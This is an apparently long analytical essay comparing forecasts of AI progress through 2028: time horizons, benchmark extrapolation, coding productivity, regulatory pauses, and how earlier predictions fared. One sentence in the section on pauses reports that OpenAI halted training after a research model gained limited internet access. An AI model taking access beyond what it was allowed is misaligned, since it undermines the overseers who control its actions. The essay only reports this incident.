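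AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on work assigned by their own staff. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but the rate varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

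This pattern does not fully fit the idea that AI is good at whatever a program can check. A program can fairly easily check whether inference code gives the right outputs and runs fast, while monitoring a training run involves noticing that something looks wrong. The size of the code and the amount of company-specific knowledge a task requires may matter as much as whether a program can score the result.

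To show how much weaker AI is at real work than on tests, Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR-style time horizons at 80% reliability. For the same models, these were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found inside the company and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes inside the companies.

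Much of that difference comes from the conversion. 80,000 Hours estimates that the 80% horizon on METR's own tasks was about three hours in September 2026. The companies' figures are 15 to 20 times shorter than that, which is still a big difference but much less than 133-fold.

A horizon at 80% reliability falls sharply if some tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees hand over cannot be done as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea does not work. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. A logistic curve through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at just under three hours gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about eleven times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio was five and a half. OpenAI's agents therefore fail at many short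 tasks as well as long ones, so something other than length causes a good share of the failures. Missing context and impossible requests would both produce this pattern.

Naam's claim about growth would matter more for 2028 than the claim about levels. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than an extension of METR's trend predicts. But five months is short, and employees change what they delegate. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work and that the agents were succeeding more often. If people hand over harder tasks as soon as agents can do the easy ones, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve.

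Delegating a task to an AI agent can be worthwhile even if the agent fails about half the time. If checking the result takes twenty minutes and the agent has a 46% chance of success, handing over a three-hour task saves about an hour on average. This may be why some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, a figure that Udinmwen also reports. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

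### Whether more code becomes more software

AI is most useful in programming, so programming should show earliest whether better tools lead to more finished work. Two studies from 2026 measured this at different stages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise.

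This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code a real company accepts, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much done. Developers told to double their pull requests can split the same work into smaller ones, and a company usually undoes only the changes that cause obvious trouble.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

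A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be true. If writing code takes up a fraction f of the work of a release, and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole release becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A 180% increase in coding activity gives s = 2.8. For releases to rise by a factor of 1.3, coding's share of the work, f, must then be about 0.36. The other tasks, such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing with users and fixing what they find, would make up nearly two thirds of the work. With these numbers, even AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%. The estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

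One member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted this sort of result, expecting thousands or millions of bottlenecks that would become visible only after other processes had sped up enormously. However, f reflects the tools people had at the time of the study. If agents learn to review and test code well, those stages will speed up too and the 56% limit will no longer apply. The lag in downloads reflects a different constraint, because people have limited time to try new software and better AI does not give them more.

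### The reply from mathematics

People who expect faster change answer that sceptics once said similar things about mathematics. In 2022, one group of experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and one group of skilled general forecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025. By autumn 2026, AI was helping to solve problems that had been open for decades, which requires far more than the routine calculation early systems could do.

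Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but this progress changed Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

But mathematics is the easiest subject to check, so we can learn little from its history about work that nobody can score. That history supports Patel's forecast only to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics, and the resemblance is partial. A program can score a newly trained model, which helps a great deal, but many ideas can only be tested with an expensive training run, and METR's evaluation designs show that other parts of the job still rely on human opinion.

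Patel does not claim that present systems can do ordinary jobs. A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that they saw no sign of this there. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that models' weak ability to learn does limit their productivity, and that anyone who looks at GPT-6 and concludes it could automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". Patel expects AI to automate AI research first, and the systems produced by that research to automate other work. Kokotajlo similarly expects the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research is automated. Both could therefore be right even if offices change very little in 2027, so the state of ordinary work is a poor early test of their forecasts.

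### Results that would favour each side

Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easy to check, but they are a poor test of which view is right because people with shorter timelines expect at least as much progress. If AI still cannot finish most unfamiliar video games or fold laundry at a reasonable speed by the end of 2027, progress will have been slower than even Erdil expected.

The horizon inside AI companies would be more informative. OpenAI's starting point is 12 minutes at 80% reliability, which would grow to nearly ten hours after two years if it doubled every 4.3 months, or a little over two hours if it doubled every seven. If the horizon inside companies were still under an hour in late 2028 while METR's horizons had grown to many months, the slower view would look right about capability as well as use. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to keep a fixed sample of old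 tasks and report which ones people could complete.

The argument from judgement for the slower view would be much weaker if METR's researchers began using evaluations that AI had designed, or if maintainers accepted AI's code changes as often as those from experienced colleagues. It would be stronger if the grades for evaluation design stayed near "borderline" for another two years while AI kept improving at mathematics and programming. Better judgement would be most convincing on kinds of work for which developers had made no special training data, because otherwise it might show only that developers had extended RL to judgement one task at a time.

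Software releases and use could also begin to grow nearly as fast as the amount of code, which would mean that AI was removing the bottlenecks around programming too. If they did not, that alone would be little evidence about capability, because customers and managers could be limiting that growth. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy of 2028 even if AI companies had by then built the systems that Kokotajlo expects.

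## Why the same measurements yield different forecasts

Forecasters can agree about feedback, data and the pace of change in offices, and still publish dates more than a year apart. Before any view of AI comes into it, each of them has to pick a measure, a starting figure, a period of history and a curve. On an exponential trend it is easy to work out how much each choice matters. If two options give time horizons that differ by a factor of k, and the horizon doubles every d months, they lead to dates that differ by

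d × log₂ k

months. A factor of two is worth one doubling time, and a factor of ten is worth about 3.3 of them.

### The required success rate

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The first is about ten times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. Closing that gap would take 14 months if horizons double every 4.3 months, and almost two years if they double every seven. A forecaster who requires AI to succeed at twelve-hour tasks 80% of the time will therefore give a date one to two years later than one who requires 50%.

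For GPT-5 the ratio was only 5.5 to one on the figures that tdo reproduced, and at the faster rate a horizon grows by that factor in about ten and a half months. The method of fitting the curve may explain why reliability appears to have fallen behind between August 2025 and February 2026. In METR's equation the ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. METR estimates β separately for each model, and a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too flat and the ratio too large.

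To show the effect, METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model never failed on a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours.

Fithian and METR both found that using one steepness for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than using a separate one for each. With a shared steepness, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.2 to 1, about the same as for GPT-5, and the difference shrinks from 14 months to 10.

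### The starting figure

Two forecasters who both choose 50% reliability still need a figure for today's systems. The table shows how much that figure can vary for Opus 4.6 alone. It also gives each difference from METR's main figure in months, assuming one doubling every 4.3 months.

| Measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Months of progress from METR's main figure |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 38 hours | 7.2 ahead |
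| METR, all tasks | 12 hours | 0 |
| METR, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 2.8 behind |
| METR, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3.2 behind |
| METR, private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours | 5.0 behind |

The highest and lowest figures for one model are a year of progress apart. WeirdML's figure is probably too high because it relies on AI models' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Dividing it by three to eight, in line with its creator's own estimates, gives roughly 5 to 13 hours, so the two projects may not disagree.

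The drop on private tasks has a different cause. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a few of these that involve optimising machine-learning code, including one where it always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine and reflect unusual skill at this kind of problem. A few tasks can evidently change a leading model's horizon by 40%, even if the scores are genuine.

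METR also corrected its own error in March 2026, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. That reduction equals about six weeks of progress, which is small by comparison.

### One jump in April 2026

The choice of period changes the growth rate itself, so its effect increases with the length of the forecast. In January, METR calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, which imply 13-fold and almost 300-fold growth over two years. A short period is more likely to reflect how developers train models today, but it contains few models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR based its first suggestion of a faster rate since 2024 on six data points.

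Claude Mythos Preview is an extreme case. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and withheld it from the public. The score on AECI, Anthropic's internal index, rose from roughly 153 to roughly 161, a gain that would have taken about six months at the previous rate.

Anthropic estimated how much progress had sped up by splitting the history of its models in two and fitting a straight line to each part. With the split at Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.9. With the split one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Over two years, the earlier split implies 3.7 years of progress at the old pace, and the later split implies 8.6 years. A forecaster would get about the same total as the later split by assuming that the pace starts at double the old one and doubles every year.

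Extrapolating the jump as a time horizon gives absurd results. If horizons had been doubling every three months, two months of progress at 4.3 times that pace would have raised the horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to about 87 hours for Mythos Preview. If progress had then continued at three times the original pace, roughly midway between Anthropic's two estimates, the horizon would have doubled every month and reached 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks, by early September. GPT-6 Astra came out that month with a horizon of about one working week, so the extrapolation was about 70 times too high after only five months.

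Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview by nine days, was back on the old trend line. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's jump to discoveries by its human researchers and said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. Such a discovery can raise capability once without changing its growth rate.

Dismissing Mythos Preview as an outlier would also have been a mistake. METR later estimated progress over the whole year to October 2026 at about 29 points a year, almost exactly the rate from the earlier split. The less dramatic of the two estimates available in April was therefore the better one, and it already showed that the pace of progress had nearly doubled.

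### The shape of the curve

An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, while on a faster-than-exponential one, such as Cotra's naive extrapolation, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A levelling-off curve grows exponentially at first and then approaches a ceiling. The usual equation for such a curve, called logistic, is

h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

where h₀ is the horizon today, K is the ceiling, d is the early doubling time and t is the number of months from now. As long as the horizon is far below K, the curve is almost the same as an exponential.

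The table compares four curves, each with a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and an initial doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Curve | Horizon in September 2025 | Horizon in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 5.8 hours | 48 weeks |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 7.9 hours | 215 weeks (4 years) |
| Ceiling of 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.9 hours | 25 weeks |
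| Ceiling of 400 hours (ten working weeks) | 6.3 hours | 8 weeks |

The four curves differ by a factor of less than 1.4 for September 2025, but by more than 25 for September 2028. METR's interval for GPT-5, which led on METR's measure in September 2025, ran from about two to eight hours, a range that includes all four curves' values for that month.

The accelerating curve, extended back to September 2023, gives a horizon of about 44 minutes, and the constant one gives about 7. METR's figure for that year's versions of GPT-4 is between 3 and 4 minutes, so it is very unlikely that doublings have been getting 10% quicker since then. But an acceleration that began in late 2025, when METR thinks AI started to speed up work at Anthropic, would not show up in data from 2023.

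Forecasters cannot detect a ceiling from older data, because a curve that levels off is closer to an exponential the further back one looks. Years of exponential growth are therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near. Forecasters who expect growth to level off before 2028 need a reason beyond the older data, such as a shortage of chips or training data.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so even whether a trend looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Over the same years, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially while Epoch's capabilities index has risen in roughly straight lines. A forecaster who uses the index will see steady progress where one who uses the time horizon sees explosive growth, although both could be using results from the same models.

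### Why long tasks are hard to measure

These choices matter more because the newest measurements are the least certain. METR's revised suite had few long tasks and none longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the model's horizon was 87 hours, it was almost three times as long as the longest task, so no result on the suite could have confirmed it. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and it completed two, but three tasks are far too few to determine a horizon.

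The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 16 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months. METR thinks the selection of tasks causes most of this uncertainty. Because there are so few very long tasks, the upper end of the fitted curve depends mainly on the equation and on how the model does on shorter tasks.

The human times are also noisy. Fithian notes that 29% of the task times are expert estimates rather than timings. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

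Noise this large widens the interval and can also bias the horizons. The tasks with the longest estimated times are partly long and partly overestimated, so their true lengths are probably shorter on average, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. METR tried to remove this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Capping every task time at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

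Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raises horizons by a similar proportion, so the two corrections might roughly cancel.

METR's November 2026 suite extends the range, but Faisal describes the human times for its added tasks as estimates too. Tasks that take weeks may pose a deeper problem. Cotra argues that hardly any work is a single year-long task in the way that fixing a bug is a single one-hour task. People usually can't split up a one-hour fix, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces and work on them in parallel. If all long projects were like this, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the pieces.

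Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Still, the idea suggests that going from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon could be much easier than the twelvefold difference implies. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead. Until somebody settles how to measure them, horizons of many months are hard to interpret even in principle.

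### How to extend a benchmark score

Scores on an ordinary benchmark pose a different problem, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A straight line through them will eventually break through the ceiling, and it usually underestimates progress from a low score. Forecasters can avoid this by converting the score p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the equation behind Epoch's index, the log-odds of a score are α(C − D), where C is capability and α and D are the benchmark's slope and difficulty. Because α and D are fixed, if C rises linearly over time, the log-odds do too.

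Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 10% in a year. A straight line adds eight points a year and predicts 26% after two more years. Continuing to multiply by five gives 250%, which is impossible. In log-odds, the score went from −3.89 to −2.20, a gain of 1.70. Adding the same gain each year gives

| Year | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 2% |
| 1 | −2.20 | 10% |
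| 2 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 77% |
| 4 | 2.89 | 95% |

The forecast for year 3 is about three times the straight-line forecast, though both use the same two scores. AI systems seem to go from failing almost all of the benchmark to almost solving it in two years, although the pace of improvement hasn't changed.

Near the top of a test's range, equal steps in log-odds appear as tiny changes in the percentage score. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and is as large a step in log-odds as going from 50% to 67%. On a test of 50 questions, a single answer separates 98% from 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the scores no longer measure how fast models are improving. Faulty questions make this worse. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, an excellent model will stay near 95%, and an outsider may conclude that progress has stopped.

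Guessing also distorts low scores, since random answers on a four-option test average 25%. Forecasters should subtract the score expected from guessing before converting to log-odds. They should also be careful with a score as low as 2%, because one or two lucky answers can change its log-odds a great deal.

### Released and unreleased models

Forecasts also cover different models. METR's chart covers public models, and METR warns that it is not a complete record even of those. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 the chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Forecasts of automated AI research concern systems inside a company, which may use them for months before anyone outside can test them.

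If time horizons double every 4.3 months and a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, the internal model's horizon is about 1.6 times as long. With a nine-month lead, it is more than four times as long. A constant lead shifts every date by the same amount, but a growing lead also lowers the growth rate measured from public models. If the lead grew from three months to nine over the two years to late 2028, public models would make only 18 months of progress in that time. Their horizons would grow 18-fold, while those of internal models would grow 48-fold.

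Companies sometimes hold back their strongest model, as happened with Mythos Preview, so their employees can have good reasons to expect faster progress than outsiders do. But more access does not guarantee agreement. METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret Anthropic's internal evidence.

### Pauses, new laws and shortages

Some forecasts assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development, while others account for the chance that somebody will. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. Erdil's 20% chance of better-than-expert AI before 2029 may or may not account for a possible slowdown.

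The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by late 2028 without interference and a 20% chance with it, and thinks interference is 25% likely. The overall chance is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The same person could honestly publish either 60% or 50%, and a reader who saw both might think they came from people who disagreed about AI.

Interference with AI development has already happened. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. Even if both pauses had halted all progress, they would have delayed it by about 25 days and left the horizon about an eighth shorter, a difference much too small for METR to detect.

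A proposal from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, could have a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls for a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation takes g months to develop and all progress stops for a wait of w months, the time lost out of 24 months is

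24 × w / (g + w)

| Time to develop a generation | Lost with a 60-day wait | Lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 10.3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 3.4 months | 4.8 months |

With six-month generations, the horizon would grow 13- to 18-fold in two years instead of 48-fold. The new rule would change the forecast about as much as the choice between METR's slow and fast growth rates.

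These figures are close to the maximum, however, because researchers could keep developing AI with the previous model during the wait. If that model let them work at 80% of the speed the new one would allow, each wait would delay progress by only a fifth of its length, and with six-month generations the total delay would be about one and a half to two months. The delay would be longer if each new model sped up research by much more than this, so the proposal would slow progress most when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, which is the situation that worries the proposal's supporters.

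Whether any such law passes depends on politics. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". Amodei also opposes a general pause, which could delay progress far longer than a wait between generations. A chip shortage could have a comparable effect without any law. If it slowed progress by a quarter for one year, it would remove three months of progress.

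Forecasts can make interference more likely. Fithian writes that METR's chart helped build support for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Anyone who expects very fast progress if nobody interferes should therefore put a higher chance on somebody trying to stop it.

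## How earlier short-range forecasts turned out

One way to judge forecasts for 2028 is to check how similar forecasts turned out. In August 2023, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found much the same for the 18 months to October 2026.

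By Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and most finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament. Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, therefore has some interest in showing that doubters were wrong, but also acknowledges having underestimated progress in several forecasts.

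### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

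The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
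| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One team said its members disagreed mainly about whether to project from very recent trends or take a long view. Those who took the long view pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. That was a sensible reason for doubt in 2022, but projecting from recent trends worked better on these four questions.

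The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered climate, energy and weapons. The superforecasters also overestimated progress in one new technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

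Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the algorithm. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

### The LEAP panel

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

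The median expert predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Todd reports that the best score was 94% by September 2026. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025.

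In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

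The experts' forecast was too low, but by less than it seems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the experts had predicted about two correct answers, GPT-5.2 solved five, and 53% would be eight. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved just one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon have not yet resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and gave the current horizon as 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

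Todd, who forecast six hours, counts the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours as another underestimate, but it may be too early to say. An estimate by 80,000 Hours put the 80% horizon at still about three hours in September, so the experts' forecast could turn out nearly right if no newer model does much better by the end of December.

The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert predicted that AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen in early 2027 even at one doubling every seven months. On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of Todd's ranking.

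The panel's best-known figure, a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, is a forecast of other people's judgement rather than of AI progress itself. LEAP asked its members which of three scenarios the average panelist would say in 2030 was closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers pointed out the difference, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert also gave a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI hardly improved on its 2025 level, which is now very hard to believe, whatever the panelists say in 2030.

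### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about whether AI could solve problems that no human had solved. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics was about 2054. They had in mind problems like the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.

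The LEAP experts expected progress sooner. In LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025), which closed in mid-September, they gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. Their median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them put it below 30%. OpenAI used AI to solve one in September 2026.

Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, was one of the few who came close. In July 2025 he thought AI would probably produce world-class mathematicians within a year. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

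### Forecasters who follow AI closely

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Many were early in AI careers, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), people who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, part-way through the survey, were generally more optimistic about progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

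| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
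| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group forecast benchmark results well. Its FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than most LEAP members' forecasts for the end of 2026, although LEAP members made theirs at least seven months later. But the group underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how worried the public would be. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the results do not favour either side on longer-range questions.

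Cotra came third in this survey but still underestimated AI progress in 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half of the 24-hour time horizon that Cotra forecast for the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

By September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, had passed the original forecast and reached the top of the range Cotra had thought likely. The corrected forecast could still be too high, because if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours in early September to about 85 hours at the end of December.

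Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, this almost certainly won't happen, which is the outcome Cotra considered 90% likely.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Some well-known forecasts for 2025 predicted much faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In late 2024, Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed.

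Amodei's forecast shows how much wording can matter. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, marks it false and rejects lines of code as a relevant measure, because anyone can write a script that generates endless code. One reader replied that lines are a natural way to measure code. Another cited an evaluation that found the forecast false even when measured by lines of code at Anthropic.

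Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it usually takes six to 18 months. Musk's forecast was further off than that. A year after his deadline, the best systems could solve famous problems in mathematics but still failed at many ordinary office tasks. Amodei also said in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast has a year left.

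In jessicata's collection, most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, but a leading model got 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was about nine months too early.

These results differ from Todd's largely because of who made the forecasts. People who publish bold predictions about next year tend to expect a lot to happen, as jessicata acknowledges. Everyone on LEAP's panel gets the same question, including people who would never have published a forecast of their own.

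*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress had been 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

The score depends on how one averages the predictions. In the February assessment, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The published graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress in METR's 80% horizon was 66% as fast as on that graph but 104% as fast as on the intended curve.

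The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%, and underestimated revenue. It predicted that OpenAI would be making $18 billion a year at the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

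### Why so many forecasts were too low

Many forecasters expected growth to slow towards its older rate. For example, the LEAP experts predicted that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. That implies one doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's trend since 2019. If they had assumed the rate since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, they would have predicted 5.8 hours.

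Todd made a milder version of the same mistake, often choosing numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Even *AI 2027* underestimated the current rate. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened an estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5.

Another mistake was to treat percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. Todd admits treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. At the same number of points per month, they would have reached about 70% by September 2026. Extrapolating the same scores in log-odds gives about 91%, close to the actual 94%.

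But that success depends on starting from 2%. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score jumped to 24%. A forecaster who started from there would have predicted about 55% using log-odds or 53% using a straight line, both far too low. Log-odds prevent an arithmetic error, but they don't help a forecaster choose which of two scores a few weeks apart to start from.

Forecasters also assumed that AI would take much longer to solve new problems than hard exercises. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd thought that reaching them might be different from having an original insight. The LEAP experts seem to have agreed, since their median forecast was that AI would solve three quarters of FrontierMath by 2030, but they gave it only a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem by then. The assumption was reasonable in 2025, when there was hardly any evidence either way,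 but several forecasts relied on it and were wrong as a result.

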